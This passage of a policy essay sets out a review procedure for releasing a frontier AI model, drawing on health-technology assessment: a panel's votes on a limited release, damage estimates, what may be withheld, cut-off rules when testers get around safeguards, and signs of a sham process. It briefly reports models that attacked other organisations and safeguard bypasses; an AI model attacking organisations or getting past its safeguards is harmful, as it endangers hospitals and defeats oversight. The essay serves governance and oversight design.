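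The panel receives the table of net benefits, along with harms that are hard to measure in dollars, such as deaths when an attack shuts down a hospital. None of the eight established health bodies that Oortwijn and her co-authors compared settles such trade-offs with a weighted formula, though committee members often like that method. Five discuss the criteria case by case, and three, including NICE, use decision rules. The lab's panel discusses the criteria and votes 8 to 5 for a limited release. The five dissenters would rather delay because they give more weight to the top of the range, and the draft includes their argument.

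A hospital association objects to the estimate that a limited release would cause only a tenth of the damage. When a software maker publishes an update to repair a flaw, criminals can study the update to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed it. Small hospitals often take weeks to install updates, so the association thinks the true share is a quarter. If it is right, the advantage of a limited release over a delay falls from $48 million to $21 million at the best guess, and delay becomes the better option above $73 million a month instead of $100 million.

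The panel accepts the association's figure. It still recommends a limited release, now by 7 votes to 6, but only if the lab starts with 80 organisations instead of 200 and pays for help with updates at small hospitals. The Canadian managers wanted to limit such reviews to new information, factual errors and faults in the process. That rule would allow the association's objection but exclude objections about fairness, like the farmer's, so the lab should hear both kinds.

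Six of the eight health bodies' committees only give advice, while those in Germany and the United Kingdom make binding recommendations. The lab could make its panel's recommendation binding in one direction, so that the board's committee could still delay the release but could not release the model more widely than the panel recommended. The final decision includes a reply to every challenge.

The limited release expires after three months unless the panel renews it, so the lab must make its case again before the full release. The monitoring lead must cut off access within 24 hours if testers find a reliable way around the safeguards. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within an hour, access ends automatically. The panel also meets again if the assessors' best estimate of the damage rises above $73 million a month.

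### What the lab may withhold

The lab has good reason to keep some of this material secret. Its tests found flaws that software makers have not yet fixed, and the safety case describes requests that get past the safeguards. Publishing either would help criminals. The lab has no comparable reason to hide the criteria, the range of damage, the votes or the dissent.

The assessors, all 13 panel members, the board's committee and the regulator see all the material. The panel can divide its meetings into public and closed parts, as NICE's committees do. The hospital association may nominate a security expert to read the withheld material in confidence and submit a private objection. For everyone else, the lab marks each gap and says why it is there, and the outside panel members state whether the withheld material strengthens or weakens the case for release.

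Most of the secrecy can also be temporary. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its users have had 90 days to install the update, the lab can publish the test result.

### Delay, cost and a fast track

The lab would need the first 21 days for testing anyway, so the procedure adds 28 days. Outsiders therefore lose about a month of limited release. If the hospital association is right, that month is worth roughly $25 million at the best guess ($40 million of benefits minus $15 million of damage). At the top of the damage range, outsiders gain from the wait, because even a limited release would do $60 million of damage a month for $40 million of benefits.

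The procedure would cost much less than the delay. Thirteen panel members paid $2,000 a day for ten days would cost $260,000. If the assessors, the challenge officer and the lawyers brought the total to $2 million, and a full release would earn the lab $100 million in its first month, the delay would cost the lab 50 times as much as the procedure.

Labs have recently accepted waits about this long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating, long enough for a two-week challenge period. But OpenAI was still working on the safeguards for part of that time, so challengers would not have had a finished safety case to examine. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving future models. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026)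 quotes him as saying that this was much shorter than the 60 days or more he had also discussed.

Amodei's promise concerns use inside the company. A release procedure can easily miss such use, as the Hugging Face attack showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. The lab should therefore have its assessors and at least a few outside panel members approve the safeguards before its own staff use the model widely. Otherwise the 28 days would protect the public only from risks created by customers' use of the model, and not from those created by the lab's own use.

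Minor updates do not need all of this. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a safety case allows for some later improvement, including extra training that uses up to 10 percent of the original training compute, and the developer has to write a new safety case for anything beyond that. An update that stayed within such a limit, kept the same safeguards and reached no new group of users could go through in five working days. The head of the assessment team would sign a short public notice, and any panel member could send the update to the full procedure.

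The lab would have to add up the compute used in its updates. Four updates that each used 3 percent of the original compute would look minor individually, but the fourth would bring the total to 12 percent and require a full review.

### Following every step and changing nothing

A cynical lab could produce every document in the table without letting any of them affect the release. It promises its largest customers a launch date, then uses early test results to write criteria that the model will meet. It fills the outside seats with people who hope for consulting work from the lab. It publishes a 600-page draft on 20 December, just before the holidays, and answers each challenge by saying that it has considered the point carefully. It calls the release limited but gives 40,000 approved customers access.

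Comparing dates would expose some of this. *Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment*, a task force report from two professional societies, defines deliberation as weighing arguments and evidence "to guide a subsequent decision". If the lab signed launch contracts before the panel met, its decision did not follow the deliberation. A regulator can also compare the date of the criteria with the lab's records of its first tests, including informal ones.

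A deadline that nobody may move is another warning sign. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, describes two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about security months before its models attacked other organisations. The executives told them that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep to the release schedule. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

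David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule when he left, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the rapid pace of launches left too little room for care. If he is right, adding another report to each launch could make matters worse by giving the same people even less time to think.

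It would also be suspicious if no challenge ever altered a decision, but outsiders would need to see many decisions before concluding this. If an honest lab changed one draft in five on average, it would still have a 51 percent chance of changing none of its first three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The chance falls to 11 percent after ten drafts and about 1 percent after twenty. Two years without a change would therefore be weak evidence against a lab with a handful of major releases a year. Outsiders should also check whether the changes are substantive, like the cut from 200 organisations to 80, since a lab could improve its record by correcting a few words each time.

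Readers can learn more from the minutes than from the final votes. Oortwijn and colleagues warn that a health body may publish minutes that contain only its decision and none of the arguments. The lab's minutes should show the hospital association's point about updates, who doubted it and why the panel accepted it. Readers should also expect some split votes, because a panel that always agrees on a range as wide as $20 million to $240 million was probably filled with people who think alike.

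How a lab treats dissenters also matters. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. One of them had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what contact with outside experts the company allowed. They deny wrongdoing, and the letter gives only their side of the dispute. If their account of the mood is accurate, a dissent report from inside the company would be worth less, because its author might leave out the most serious criticism. An auditor could interview people who have written dissent reports and check whether they still work at the lab and on what.

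The Canadian managers judged success by whether priorities and resources had shifted, and whether the losers as well as the winners felt they had been treated fairly. None of them named meeting the four conditions as a measure of fairness. In the lab's case, an auditor could check how much compute went to the promised safety work during the three months, and ask the hospitals whether anyone had helped them install the updates.

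A regulator could also test the assessors and the panel. Once a year, it could plant a serious error in a safety case for an invented model and give them the case without telling them it was a test. If they approved the invented model, their approval of real models would be weak evidence that those models were safe.
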